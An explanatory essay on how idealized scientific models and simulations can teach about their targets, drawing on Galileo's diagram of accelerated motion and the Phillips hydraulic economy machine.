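# How simulation models that are not true can still teach us about the world

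## What a model is and in what sense it is not true

A scientific model is something people study in order to learn about something else. It may be a physical object, such as a small wooden car in a wind tunnel, a set of equations, or a computer program. Scientists use models to reason about atoms, animal populations, epidemics and national economies. Nearly all models leave out most of their subject, and many misdescribe the rest. For example, physicists assume surfaces without friction, and economists assume people who know everything. Yet people who work with such models often learn something about the world, or at least believe they do. Philosophers of science have long argued about how this can happen. The answer also matters outside philosophy, because governments and companies act on the results of models.

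### Models, targets and simulations

Nguyen and Frigg's *Scientific Representation* starts with the example of a shipbuilder. A shipping company finds its ocean liner, the SS Monterey, too slow for the route to Honolulu, and the shipbuilder must work out how powerful an engine the ship needs to carry a given load at a given speed. A wrong guess would be expensive, so the shipbuilder makes a small copy of the hull, pulls it through a long tank of water and measures the resistance. The small hull is the model, and the liner is the target, the part of the world that the shipbuilder wants to learn about. A target can also be a type of thing, as when the same small hull stands for every ship of that shape.

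Measurements made on even a careful replica have to be translated before they tell us anything about the real ship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* points out that an engineer with a ship model at a scale of 1:100 cannot find the ship's resistance by multiplying the model's resistance by a hundred. The two resistances are related in a complicated, nonlinear way, and working out that relation takes a good deal of fluid mechanics.

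A simulation is a step-by-step run of a model, usually on a computer, to see how it behaves. *The Philosophy and Epistemology of Simulation* (Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich 2010) compares several definitions. Paul Humphreys once limited the word to computer methods for exploring mathematical models that nobody can solve by ordinary mathematical analysis, while Stephan Hartmann applied it to any process that imitates another process. A scale model of San Francisco Bay, about an acre and a half in size, in which pumps imitate the tides and rivers, is therefore a simulation under Hartmann's definition but not Humphreys's. Hartmann's broader definition is more useful for asking how people learn from models, because physical and computer models raise much the same difficulty.

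The computer program typically starts from initial values, uses the equations to calculate how those values change over a very short time, and repeats this thousands of times. The result is a long list of numbers rather than a formula. Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich use a smallpox study of Portland, Oregon, to show how the model and the simulation differ. The model is a table of about 181,000 places in the city and the times at which each inhabitant enters and leaves them. The simulation begins when the researchers add some infected people and watch the disease spread.

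### Three ways of not being true

People who call a model false can mean quite different things by it, and not all of them are grounds for worry.

People who say that a model is not true may mean only that it is an object, and so not the kind of thing that can be true or false. Callender and Cohen (2006), in *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation*, remark that there is something wrong with calling a toy aeroplane true or false, and that the same goes for the models of physics and biology. The philosopher Ronald Giere held a similar view even of models that exist only in the imagination. He considered them abstract objects rather than statements, so truth belongs to what people say about how a model resembles the world. The small hull in the tank is "not true" in this sense, but that is no reason to distrust it.

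A more serious charge is that the model's description includes statements that are false of the world. Mäki's *Models and the locus of their truth* takes an extreme case from Johann Heinrich von Thünen, who in 1826 published what some call the first economic model. Von Thünen asked readers to imagine a large town in the middle of a fertile plain, cut off by wilderness. Mäki lists sixteen assumptions behind the model and its later versions, including that there are no hills or navigable rivers, the soil is equally good everywhere, the town takes up no space, and the farmers are perfectly informed and maximize their revenues. Under these conditions, farming settles into rings around the town. Milk and vegetables come from close by because they spoil, grain comes from further out, and livestock comes from the edge because animals can walk to market. The assumptions and the rings are false as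 a description of actual farmland, but they are true of the imagined plain, which is what von Thünen was describing.

Finally, a claim that somebody draws from the model about the target may turn out false. This is the failure that does damage, and it need not have much to do with false assumptions of von Thünen's kind. Another of Nguyen and Frigg's examples shows why. A stunt planner wants a car to jump across a half-open drawbridge and needs to know how fast it must go. The planner imagines a perfect sphere rolling up a slope in a vacuum, with no other matter in the universe except the Earth. If the closed bridge has length *l* and each half rises to an angle α, the gap between the two halves is *l*(1 − cos α). A sphere that leaves the slope at speed *v* comes back down to the same height after travelling a distance of *v*² sin 2α / *g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Setting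 the two equal gives the lowest safe speed:

*v* = √( *g l* (1 − cos α) / sin 2α )

For a bridge 60 metres long, opened to 30 degrees, the formula gives about 9.5 metres per second, or 34 kilometres an hour. Now suppose that someone has measured the angle wrongly and that it is really 60 degrees. The car then needs about 66 kilometres an hour, and a driver who trusts the first figure ends up in the river. The vacuum, though a far more outlandish falsehood than a misread angle, does almost no harm, since air hardly slows a heavy car in a flight of one second. (The sphere is more doubtful. A real car has a front end that can dip.)

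A model that leads to a wrong answer is still a model of its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) requires any theory of scientific representation to allow for this, because a model can only misrepresent something it represents. Unlike truth on most views, accuracy comes in degrees and depends on what the model is used for. Nguyen and Frigg observe that accuracy to within five millimetres is excellent for an architect's model but hopeless for a model of a molecule.

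Mäki argues that a model itself can still be true. Economists under attack for their assumptions often reply that models are bound to be false, or that they are neither true nor false, and he finds both replies evasive. On his account, von Thünen's false assumptions work like the controls in a laboratory experiment. They remove the influence of rivers, hills and varying soil to isolate the effect of distance from the market. In the model, rents are higher near the town and transport costs are higher far from it, and farmers settle where the two balance. If real farmers also respond to those two costs, the model has captured a truth about them, even though nobody will ever find the rings on a map. Mäki accepts that some truths can be reached only by dropping the false assumptions one at a time, adding first a river and then a second town, but he rejects the usual view that this is always how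 one gets nearer the truth.

That seems right if distance has the same effect in a real countryside as on the imagined plain. Studying the imagined plain cannot show whether it does, so someone has to find that out by other means. Once this is clear, the dispute between Giere and Mäki is largely about what to call "true". We can avoid it, and lose little, by calling only claims true or false, not models.

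### Leaving out and distorting

The deliberate falsehoods in a model are called idealizations, and philosophers distinguish two kinds. Aristotelian idealization leaves things out. A model of the planets, for example, may give their positions over time but ignore their colour, chemistry and weather. Galilean idealization distorts things, as when the same model treats each planet as a perfect sphere. Distortions can be drastic. Callender and Cohen mention a standard model in genetics that assumes an infinite number of rabbits to rule out the chance fluctuations that affect the genes of any finite population.

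Philosophers disagree about whether leaving something out of a description can make it false. Some define omission as saying nothing false, as when a description does not mention a planet's colour. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allow that an omission can introduce a falsehood when the missing factor makes a difference. The second view is hard to reject for mathematical models, because an equation with no term for air resistance gives exactly the same answer as one in which air resistance is zero. The stunt planner who forgets about the air gets the same speed as the one who imagines it away. The important thing is how much difference the missing factor would have made.

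In *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, Mäki suggests reading such assumptions as clumsy versions of other claims, which may be true. "There is no air" might mean that the air makes too little difference to matter for this jump, which one can check. But it might also mean only that the mathematics is too hard with the air included, which is no reason to trust the answer. A reader often cannot tell from the model which of these its maker meant.

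For some distortions, we can test whether a model's conclusions carry over to real systems. If a puck's motion on smoother and smoother ice approaches its motion on frictionless ice, then conclusions about the frictionless rink roughly hold for a real one. The test can fail, because some systems behave quite differently at the ideal limit than they do near it. Some philosophers also hold that certain distortions cannot be removed from a model without wrecking it. Wimsatt observes in *False Models as Means to Truer Theories* that even the best theories make idealizations or other false assumptions. Rejecting every model with a false description would therefore mean rejecting almost all of science.

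### From the model to the target

That leaves the puzzle of how anyone learns about a target from its model, since someone could know everything about the model and still know nothing about the target. The stunt planner's formula follows from the assumptions by algebra, and anyone can check it, but it is a result about a sphere. American Scientist's *The Truth about Models* makes the same point about simulations, which by themselves show at best what a set of physical assumptions implies.

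Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, divide the reasoning into two steps. The investigator first establishes a conclusion about a stand-in, then applies it to the target. Some of their colleagues thought that computer simulation called for a new philosophy of science, and they replied that people reason this way everywhere. Medical researchers infer from mice to people, and engineers from a wing in a wind tunnel to a wing in flight. This second step differs from ordinary generalization, such as from some mice to all mice, because the stand-in and the target are different kinds of thing. Computers have made the first step much more powerful but have not obviously helped with the second.

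Philosophers call this surrogative reasoning, a term that Contessa credits to Chris Swoyer in *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning*. Contessa's example is the map of the London Underground. The map and the Underground's logo both stand for the network, but a passenger can use only the map to work out how to get from Holborn to Finsbury Park. Borrowing terms from logic, Contessa calls an inference from the map valid if it follows from the map on its standard reading, and sound if its conclusion is also true of the network. For example, a map from the 1930s shows no direct line between Euston and Oxford Circus. A passenger who concludes from it that there is no direct train today has made a valid inference but not a sound one, because the Victoria line now runs between the two stations.

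Someone who knows that London has gained lines since the 1930s can still get a lot of use out of the old map, because they won't assume that a connection missing from the map is also missing from the city. They can't learn from the map that lines have been added. Similarly, the shipbuilder needs fluid mechanics to turn a reading from the tank into a figure for the liner, and the small hull does not supply it. Philosophers disagree about how to describe the link between a model and its target in general. Some appeal to resemblance and some to shared structure, while R.I.G. Hughes divides modelling into three steps: denotation, demonstration and interpretation. Whichever account is right, a conclusion about the target needs support from outside the model.

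### Suggesting and revealing

What someone has learned from a model depends greatly on how well the claim they take from it is supported. Hodges (1991) wrote in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, a paper from the American policy research organization RAND, that "a bad model can suggest, but it cannot reveal truth." Hodges does not define the two verbs, but we can say that a model suggests a truth when its result makes a claim about the target worth investigating, and reveals a truth when its result, together with other evidence, justifies believing the claim.

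Hodges's paper has an example of each. The perfectly competitive market exists nowhere, but it may give an analyst an idea for a policy that would otherwise have been hard to come by. The analyst must find out by other means whether the policy would work. Hodges counts the formulas that relate an aircraft's design and fuel capacity to its range and payload among the rare models whose relationships are empirically sound, so he allows them to be used with more confidence. An engineer who puts good figures into these formulas has reason to believe the results.

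Hodges calls a model "bad" if it seems realistic enough to the analyst but either conflicts with data (or is grossly implausible) in some aspect it purports to represent, or has no data for or against it. A mismatch counts only in an aspect the model purports to represent. A wax hull in a towing tank is not bad for being wax, because nobody offers it as a guide to what the liner is made of. Hodges forgets this when he calls an architect's scale model bad because it is too small to live in. By his own definition it should pass, because the architect never claimed the building would be that size.

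A model can reveal or suggest something while someone is building it and finding out what fits together, as well as later, when someone runs it. People also want models to bring understanding, and some philosophers hold that a false model can do this precisely because it is false. The same model can reveal one thing and only suggest another. The hull in the tank can reveal how much resistance the liner will meet, because fluid mechanics supports that inference. If the hull also rolls alarmingly in the wake, that suggests passengers may be uncomfortable, which would be worth investigating.

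## Galileo's diagram of falling motion: denotation, demonstration and interpretation

R.I.G. Hughes set out three steps of modelling in a 1997 paper. People typically let a model and its parts stand for something in the world (denotation), work out what follows inside the model (demonstration), and read the result as a claim about the world (interpretation). His example was a drawing of a few straight lines from Galileo's *Dialogues Concerning Two New Sciences* (1638).

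Galileo wanted to know how far a body travels if it starts from rest and gains speed at a constant rate. One cannot multiply speed by time, because the speed keeps changing. His theorem is that the body travels as far as a second body moving for the same time at a steady speed equal to half the first body's final speed.

### The figure

Ducheyne, in *The Inferential and Representational Techniques in Galileo's Models of Uniformly Accelerated Motion*, explains what each line in the drawing stands for. The vertical line AB stands for the time the motion takes, from the start at A to the end at B, and each point on it stands for an instant. A horizontal line runs from each point, and its length stands for the body's speed at that instant. The length is zero at A and greatest at B, where the line is BE. Because the speed grows evenly, the ends of these lines lie on the straight line AE, and together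 the lines fill the triangle AEB.

The second body's speed never changes, so its lines are all the same length, half that of BE. They fill the rectangle AGFB, where F is the midpoint of BE. The side GF crosses the sloping line AE at its midpoint, I.

The demonstration shows that the large triangle and the rectangle have equal areas. They overlap except in two places. The small triangle AGI belongs only to the rectangle, and the small triangle IEF belongs only to the large triangle. AG and EF are parallel and each is half of BE, so the two small triangles have the same shape and size. If you cut off IEF and turn it round, it fills the gap at AGI exactly. The proof uses only geometry and requires no knowledge of motion.

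We interpret these areas as distances. Suppose a stone falls for 2 seconds and gains 10 metres per second of speed each second.

| Part of the figure | What it stands for | Value for the stone |
|---|---|---|
| AB | time of the fall | 2 seconds |
| BE | final speed | 20 metres per second |
| BF | steady speed of the second body | 10 metres per second |
| Triangle AEB | distance the stone falls | ½ × 2 × 20 = 20 metres |
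| Rectangle AGFB | distance the second body travels | 2 × 10 = 20 metres |
| Triangle AGI | how far the stone lags after 1 second | 5 metres |
| Triangle IEF | how much it makes up in the next second | 5 metres |

In the first second, the stone falls 5 metres, while a body moving at constant speed covers 10. In the next second, the stone falls 15 metres and catches up.

The rectangle's area is clearly a distance, since its sides are a speed and a time, but this is much less obvious for the triangle. Galileo treated an area as an infinite collection of lines and argued that the speeds missing from the first half of the motion are made up in the second. Ducheyne remarks that Galileo lacked the mathematics to handle this properly. A triangle twice as tall as another on the same base contains lines of the same lengths but has twice the area, so matching lines by length doesn't prove that two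 areas are equal unless the spacing matches too. In Galileo's figure the spacing does match, because the two small triangles are identical. Calculus later supplied the missing justification. If *a* is the acceleration and *T* the time, adding up the speed *at* over the whole motion gives ½*aT*², which is the steady speed ½*aT* multiplied by *T*.

Galileo's text also differs slightly from the way philosophers retell it. In Suárez's *Deflationary Representation, Inference, and Practice*, which goes through Hughes's example, the area stands for the distance. In the original, as Ducheyne describes it, the area stands for the total of the body's speeds, and a separate line, CD, stands for the distance. Galileo then infers equal distances from equal totals of speed. This inference is correct, but it depends on what speed is, and the geometry does not justify it.

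### From the triangle to a stone

The theorem was about three hundred years old when Galileo printed it. Ducheyne also calls it the Mertonian rule, after the scholars of Merton College, Oxford. Galileo also claimed that real falling bodies gain equal amounts of speed in equal times.

His first argument for this was weak. In passages reproduced in the physicist Michael Fowler's *Galileo on Uniform and Uniformly Accelerated Motion*, Galileo reasons that nature works in the simplest way, and that no way of gaining speed is simpler than gaining the same amount over and over. Sagredo, one of the three speakers in Galileo's book, accepts that an author may define a motion however he likes, but doubts that this definition fits bodies that actually fall. If the speed grows from nothing, then near the start a stone must be moving too slowly to cover a mile in a thousand years, yet we see it drop at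 once. He is in effect objecting to the sharp tip of the triangle at A.

Salviati, who speaks for Galileo, answers with the example of a block falling onto a stake. A block dropped from four cubits might drive the stake four finger-breadths into the earth. A block dropped from one cubit drives it much less far, and one dropped from the thickness of a leaf has an effect too small to notice. So the block must move very slowly at first.

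A better argument uses the theorem itself. Speed at an instant is hard to measure, but the theorem lets Galileo turn a claim about speeds into one about distances and times. If a body falls for twice as long, its average speed doubles, and it travels at that average for twice the time, so it goes four times as far. Total distances therefore grow as the squares of the times, and the distances in successive equal intervals go as the odd numbers 1, 3, 5. Our stone should fall 5, 15 and 25 metres in its first three seconds. According to Ducheyne, Galileo supported the rule of squares with experiments on inclined planes. (A ball on a slope is itself a stand-in for a falling one, so the same kind of question arises again there.)

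The triangle only suggests how stones fall until we have such measurements. We can then use it to predict how far a stone will fall in a time that nobody has tested, as long as air resistance is small.

### What Hughes did and did not claim

Hughes suggested only that looking for his three steps in a model tells us something about the kind of representation it provides. In a passage that Suárez quotes, he denies that the steps are "individually necessary and jointly sufficient" for representation. This means that a model lacking one of the steps does not refute him, but it also makes it hard to say what would.

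Giere had explained representation by a similarity between model and target, but Hughes firmly sided with the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that any two things are similar in some respect. Nguyen and Frigg give another of Goodman's objections, that similarity is normally symmetric, while representation is not. For example, Galileo's triangle represents a stone's fall without the stone representing the triangle.

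The triangle's area looks nothing like a drop of 20 metres. Once Galileo has said what the lines stand for, the figure does resemble the fall in a way, since the lines lengthen evenly as the speed grows evenly. This helps explain why the figure gives right answers. It cannot explain why the figure is about falling bodies, because the same triangle could equally represent the water that collects in a bath while somebody slowly opens the tap. Giere later added scientists' intentions to his account. Nguyen and Frigg reply that the intentions then make the model about its target, and similarity only measures how accurate the model is, which seems the right role for it.

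Hughes thinks demonstration separates models from pictures. Vermeer's *View of Delft* represents a town, but nobody works through the painting to derive a result. In a later paper on computer simulation, quoted in *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation*, Hughes grouped maps with pictures. This is doubtful, because a passenger who works out a route on the London Underground map is surely carrying out a demonstration.

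### Where errors get in

An error can enter at the first step if someone lets a line stand for the wrong quantity. Sagredo suggests that speed grows in proportion to the distance fallen, so that a body that has dropped four cubits moves twice as fast as one that has dropped two (the text is online at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science). The same triangle can represent his proposal, with AB standing for distance instead of time. The geometry is still valid, and the two small triangles are still equal. But the area is now a speed multiplied by a distance, which is not a distance, and real bodies do not fall this way.

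Galileo's refutation of the proposal that a falling body's speed is proportional to the distance it has fallen contains a mistake in demonstration. Norton and Roberts defend most of the refutation in *Galileo's Refutation of the Speed-Distance Law of Fall Rehabilitated*. Galileo showed correctly that under this law a body starting from rest would fall through every distance in the same time, but he wrongly concluded that it would fall in an instant. The time is in fact infinite, because the body has no speed until it has moved and cannot move until it has some speed, so it never starts to fall. Since Galileo was right to reject the law, a reader who checked only his conclusion would not notice the error.

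Errors of interpretation can be subtle. In the figure, AB stands for time, so the halfway point I marks the end of the first second. The stone has then reached its average speed of 10 metres per second but has fallen only 5 of its 20 metres. A reader who mistakes AB for distance could wrongly conclude that the stone is halfway to the ground, but it passes the halfway height later, at about 14 metres per second. Another error is to apply a sound result to the wrong body, such as a feather.

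Interpretation can be the longest step. In *What Are Models for?*, McBurney (2012) recalls an earlier study in which he and his colleagues listed the inferences needed to conclude from experimental evidence whether a chemical causes cancer in people. They found twelve, only one of which was statistical.

### Matching the direct route

McBurney also reports a condition for trusting the whole procedure, which comes from Robert Rosen, a theorist who worked mainly on biological systems. Denotation leads from an initial state of the world, R1, to a state of the model, M1; demonstration leads from M1 to a result, M2; and interpretation leads from M2 to a later state of the world, R2. Rosen's condition is that these three steps together must mirror some direct process in the world that leads from R1 to R2.

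For the stone, R1 is the moment of release and R2 is the stone two seconds later, 20 metres down. We can find R2 directly, by letting go of the stone and waiting, or indirectly, by drawing the triangle, finding its area and reading the number as metres. The condition holds if both methods give the same distance.

McBurney contrasts two views of how closely the two routes must match along the way. One demands that a model mirror the real process. The other, held by the economist Milton Friedman, is that a model built for prediction need only predict well. A good billiards player, for example, can foresee where a ball will go without knowing Newton's laws. Galileo's figure is somewhere between the two. It matches the fall at every instant, because the part of the triangle above a cut at any height gives the distance fallen so far. But nothing in the fall corresponds to the main step in the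 proof, where one small triangle replaces the other. The figure also doesn't give any cause for the acceleration. Salviati mentions several theories of why bodies accelerate, but he calls them fantasies and puts them aside because he wants only the properties of the motion.

The condition is hard to apply because we need the model mostly in cases where we cannot observe the direct route. In practice, people check the match in cases they can observe and then argue that the new case is relevantly similar. Galileo, for example, could time a rolling ball over short distances and rely on the rule for longer ones.

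### Is there a special problem?

In *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation*, Callender and Cohen argue that philosophers have made too much of how models represent. They say anything can represent anything if somebody stipulates that it does. You can let a salt shaker stand for Madagascar. During the American Revolution, Paul Revere and a friend agreed that one lantern in a church tower would mean the British were coming by land, and two by sea. On Callender and Cohen's view, models and lanterns both represent things because of what people have in mind, and how minds represent things is a question for the philosophy of mind.

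This looks right about denotation. Galileo opens his proof by stipulating, with the Latin word *repraesentetur*, that the line AB represents the time. Nothing else makes AB represent the time, so he could have used a horizontal line or a row of beans instead.

Nguyen and Frigg object that stipulation does not explain how anyone learns from a model. Stipulating that a salt shaker represents Madagascar teaches nobody about the island's geography. Callender and Cohen can reply that usefulness is a separate question from representation. An upturned right hand is a convenient map of Michigan because it has roughly the right shape, but a left hand could also represent Michigan, only less conveniently. Nguyen and Frigg respond that the question of usefulness still needs an answer, even if it is a separate one.

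Galileo could choose one line in his diagram to stand for time and others to stand for speed. Given those choices, the area gives a distance because of what speed and time are, whatever he had in mind. He could have declared that the area stood for the price of wine, but his theorem would then have given him no reason to believe anything about wine. So Callender and Cohen may well be right that there is no special problem about what makes a model *about* something. But they largely leave open the harder question of what entitles us to believe what we infer from it.

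### What makes an interpretation correct

Hughes does not help much with that question either. Nguyen and Frigg complain that he says little about what it means to interpret a result in terms of the target. Their own rival account adds an explicit key, like the key to a map. Suárez finds a gap at the earlier step, denotation. Saying that the diagram denotes a motion does not settle how to divide the diagram into parts, or which part corresponds to which feature of the motion. Galileo had to do further work to settle both, line by line.

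Suárez nevertheless defends the spirit of Hughes's account, which he calls deflationary. The term comes from debates about truth. "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and a deflationist thinks truths share no deeper property that explains why we call them true. Suárez thinks the same about representation. In his view, people use models in many practices, each with its own rules, and no single relation between models and targets underlies them all.

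By this standard Hughes's account is not deflationary enough, because denotation is a relation that requires something to be denoted. In 1861 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell modelled the ether, a medium supposed to carry electromagnetic waves, as a system of vortices and idle wheels. There is no ether, so the model denotes nothing, yet Maxwell reasoned with it much as Galileo reasoned with his triangle. Suárez therefore requires only that a model function as the kind of thing that denotes, as a portrait does even if its sitter never existed. He also treats "area stands for distance" as a rule of inference that lets us conclude from the equality of two areas that two distances are equal. A model then needs one set of rules for reasoning within it and another for drawing conclusions about its target.

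The rules for drawing inferences from a representation come from the practice in which it is used. After the railway bridge over the Tay in Scotland collapsed in December 1879 and took a train with it, the engineers planning a bridge over the Forth had to show that it would withstand a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot. Benjamin Baker's design used tubes for the parts under compression and open lattices, which would catch less wind, for the parts under tension. Before the bridge was built, a trained engineer could infer from the drawings that it would survive a gale, while anyone without that training would see only a picture of a bridge.

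Contessa objects that this doesn't explain how a model yields inferences about its target. I think the objection is fair against Suárez's general account, but unfair if it means that he must leave every particular case unexplained. He allows that in a given case some further condition, such as a similarity, will normally have to hold. For Galileo's triangle, the condition is that speed is the rate at which distance grows. But Suárez denies that the same explanation will work for Baker's drawings and Maxwell's wheels.

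Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022), in *Scientific Representation: An Inferentialist-Expressivist Manifesto*, want to drop denotation altogether. Most philosophers say that we may draw conclusions from a model because it represents its target. These three reverse the order: a model represents a target if and only if it has scientifically justified consequences that answer questions about the target. They list five things that scientists must establish before such a consequence counts as justified, and for the stone these would go roughly as follows:

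- **Relevance:** the figure can answer the question at hand, which is how far the stone falls, and ignoring the air will not spoil the answer.
- **Characterization:** it is physically reasonable to describe AB as the time and the side lines as speeds that grow evenly.
- **Measurement:** someone has properly measured the rate at which the stone gains speed, here about 10 metres per second in each second.
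- **Derivation:** the area really is 20.
- **No defeaters:** nothing else undermines the conclusion, such as a ledge 12 metres down.

An obvious objection is that characterization is just denotation under another name, since describing AB as the time of the fall surely lets it denote that time. The three philosophers call this the smuggling objection and reply that the description links the line to some words, not directly to the fall. Words do refer to things, but every account of models takes that for granted. On their view, saying that the figure "represents" falling endorses the inferences that people draw from it, much as saying "that's true" endorses what somebody else has just said. Nguyen and Frigg report that Sartori (2026) thinks the account still struggles to escape the objection. The dispute seems to matter little, because a user of the figure can connect the line to the fall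 either directly or through the words.

A more serious difficulty is that the account ties being a representation to being justified. Sagredo's triangle, in which speed grows with distance, was a mistake *about falling bodies*, and we can say so only if it represented them. Khalifa and his colleagues can allow for a model whose justified consequences turn out false, and they could perhaps find some justified consequence even in Sagredo's, such as that stones speed up as they fall. But on their view, a model with no justified consequences would not scientifically represent anything, even badly. Ducheyne's *Lessons From Galileo* (2006) faces the same difficulty more directly, because it makes agreement with empirical tests a condition for a model to represent. Both proposals describe what a model needs before anyone should rely on it, which is more than it needs to be about something.

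## The Phillips machine: learning from a water model of the economy

Some models have moving parts and have to be built before anyone can see what they do. In 1949 Bill Phillips and Walter Newlyn built a model of a national economy in which coloured water, standing for money, runs through clear plastic pipes and tanks. Philosophers and historians have used it to argue about when people learn from a model and what they learn about.

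Phillips was an electrical engineer from New Zealand who had studied sociology at the London School of Economics (LSE) and earned the lowest grade of degree. Newlyn, a friend from the LSE, taught economics at Leeds. According to *The Moniac* (Bissell 2007), they built a prototype that summer in a garage in Croydon, with £100 from Leeds, pumps from air force surplus and windscreen wipers from a Lancaster bomber. They demonstrated it at the LSE on 29 November 1949. A second version followed in autumn 1950. It measures about seven feet by five, according to *What if?* by the historian of economics Mary Morgan (2014). Only about a dozen machines ever existed, but buyers included Harvard, the Ford Motor Company and the central bank of Guatemala.

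### Where the water goes

The machine follows the economics of John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 treated a whole economy as one system with its own laws. The machine's tanks hold stocks, which are amounts at a given moment, such as the money in a bank account. Its pipes carry flows, which are amounts per unit of time, such as a monthly wage. In *The Phillips Machine and 3D Models in Economics*, De Vries (2024) describes each part of the second version.

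| Part of the machine | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| Tank at the bottom | money that people need for everyday payments ("working balances") |
| Flow from that tank, which a pump lifts to the top | national income |
| Branch to the left, and its return | taxes, and government spending |
| Flow down the middle | households' spending on consumption |
| Branch to the right | saving |
| Tank on the right | money beyond everyday needs ("surplus balances") |
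| Water level in that tank | the interest rate, which is low when the level is high |
| Flow out of that tank | investment, such as firms' spending on new equipment |
| Branches lower down, out and in | payments for imports and exports |
| Tank between those branches | the country's money in foreign hands |

Floats on the water control many of the valves. When the level in a tank drops, the float sinks and pulls a cord, which moves a board with a curved slot. A pin in the slot slides the valve open or shut. An operator can change the shape of the slot to adjust, for example, how strongly taxes respond to income.

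If water leaves a tank through a plain round hole near the bottom, doubling the depth increases the flow by only about 40 per cent. Phillips wanted income to double whenever working balances doubled, so he cut an outlet that narrowed towards the top.

De Vries gives an example of what happens when someone opens the investment valve further, with no foreign trade, a balanced government budget and a fixed interest rate. National income starts at €4 billion, made up of €2 billion of consumption, €1 billion of investment and €1 billion of government spending. The valve then lets through another €1 billion of investment. This water runs down into the bottom tank and raises the level, so more income flows out and up to the top. Households receive the extra billion and spend half of it. That half-billion comes round again as income, and they spend half of that, and so on. The total increase, in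 billions of euros, is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, so income settles at €6 billion. Economists call this the multiplier effect. The water flows continuously rather than in separate rounds, and a pen attached to a float draws the rise in income as a smooth curve. One trip round the machine takes about half a minute and represents three or four months.

If nobody holds the interest rate fixed, the extra investment drains the surplus tank faster than saving refills it, and the falling level raises the interest rate. The higher rate partly closes the investment valve again, which holds income down. But firms also tend to invest more once business has picked up, which pushes income up. Phillips imitated the delay in their response with a long float that has a small hole in the bottom, so that it responds slowly to a change in the water level.

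### Learning by building

People learn from models by building them (construction) and by using them (manipulation), as Morgan argued in *Learning from models* (1999). They learn much less by looking at a finished model. Construction means choosing the parts and fitting them together, and manipulation means changing the finished model and running it to see what happens.

In 1949 Phillips attended lectures on the theory of interest and thought they mixed up stocks and flows. He then wrote an essay about the standard graph of supply and demand, which plots price against quantity. He asked whether "quantity" meant the amount in existence at one moment or the amount sold per week. The graph cannot show both, so he redrew it as plumbing, adapting a textbook picture of a lavatory cistern. One pipe brings a commodity to market, another takes it away, and the tank between them holds the stocks.

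The mathematics of this tank is short. Let *u* be production, *v* consumption, *w* stocks and *p* the price, all measured as differences from a starting point where production and consumption are equal. Stocks grow by whatever people produce but do not consume, so *dw/dt* = *u* − *v*. Phillips assumed that all three depend on the price in the simplest way, *u* = *lp*, *v* = *mp* and *w* = *np*. A higher price encourages production and discourages consumption, and it goes with low stocks, so *l* is positive while *m* and *n* are negative. If consumers suddenly want an extra amount Δ*v* per week, the price changes over time as follows:

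*p* = Δ*v* / (*l* − *m*) × (1 − e^((*l* − *m*)*t*/*n*))

Suppose that consumers want 10 more tons a week. Each £1 rise in the price increases production by 3 tons a week and cuts consumption by 2, and the price rises by £1 for every 10 tons that stocks fall. The price eventually rises by 10 / (3 + 2) = £2, and after two weeks it has risen by about £1.26. If stocks have to fall by 20 tons to raise the price by £1, the price still ends up £2 higher, but takes twice as long to get there. In this model, stocks determine the price at any moment, while the way production and consumption respond to the price determines where it settles.

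Economists were having a similar argument about interest. Keynes held that the interest rate depends on the stock of money and how much of it people want to hold. Dennis Robertson, another leading economist, held that it depends on the flows of saving and borrowing. To build the machine, Phillips and Newlyn had to decide where to put the float that sets the interest rate, and they chose the surplus tank. The level of the tank therefore sets the rate at every moment, as Keynes said. But saving fills the tank and investment empties it, so the rate stays steady only when the two flows match, which fits much of Robertson's view. De Vries reports that the LSE audience was surprised to see the machine settle arguments economists had been having for years. The machine showed that the two theories could be true together, but it could not show that real interest rates behave like the level of a tank.

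The same arrangement clears up another old puzzle, whether saving must always equal investment. On the machine, saving and investment flow through different pipes and can differ for a while. The difference makes the water level in the tank rise or fall.

Other decisions drew on Newlyn's earlier experience as a clerk in the grain trade. Morgan quotes his description of messengers carrying cheques of about the same size between merchants and banks, all within ten minutes. A small stock of money can support large payments if it moves fast enough, so the builders had to think about how long money sits between payments. In the second version of the machine, a narrow opening between two small boxes makes spending lag behind income.

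The machine's builders could not fit inflation in properly, and Phillips ended up drilling a hole in one of the tubes to let water escape whenever inflation occurred. Such a difficulty can also teach a builder which part of the subject the chosen material handles badly.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the plumbing. Morgan thinks that Phillips's essay shows he did not understand the macroeconomics of his time, and Newlyn drew up the plan for a whole economy and explained it to him. Perhaps Phillips simply had a good teacher. But the writer of an essay can overlook where savings go, and the builder of the machine can't, because water that leaves one place must arrive in another.

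### Learning by running it

Phillips wanted to help students who, like him, were not expert mathematicians. In *Mechanical models in economic dynamics*, his 1950 paper on the machine, he observed that these students found it hard to handle the mathematical models that economists were increasingly using. The demonstration impressed Lionel Robbins, a senior professor at the LSE, even though he had doubts about the idea. Many people, he said, had invented machines to illustrate theories that could be explained without them.

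Newlyn thought the machine worked best with one or two students at a time, who could take part in the experiments. He wrote that it helped most when a student was trying to reconcile several ideas that seemed to conflict. A student who has read both Keynes and Robertson can open the investment valve and watch the surplus tank fall and the interest rate climb. This order of events is easy to miss in equations that give only the final balance. Morgan and Boumans (2004), in *Secrets hidden by two-dimensionality*, stress that spectators saw causes and effects unfold over time and even heard the water splashing.

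Morgan describes this kind of use as asking "what if" questions, such as what happens if the government cuts taxes or the central bank puts more money into the economy. Users could also connect two machines, one a mirror image of the other, and see how trade links two countries. Bissell believes this led to important new insights into how economies affect each other, but he gives no example.

Phillips himself may have learned the most from the machine. In 1950 he showed that adding delays to his simple model of a market makes prices swing up and down instead of settling smoothly. In 1954 he applied the engineering theory of automatic control to government policy. He argued that a government that reacts only to the present size of a problem will not fully correct it. Adding to the response for as long as the problem lasts can correct it fully, but may cause swings unless the government also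 responds to how fast the problem is changing. Bissell thinks the machine very likely helped Phillips see this. That is plausible, but Phillips was an engineer before he was an economist, and he had also worked with a specialist in control theory.

The evidence about ordinary students is mostly their own fond memories and their teachers' enthusiasm. A proper comparison of building a model with using one would require an experiment, and researchers have since run some with computer simulations.

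### Partly independent of theory and data

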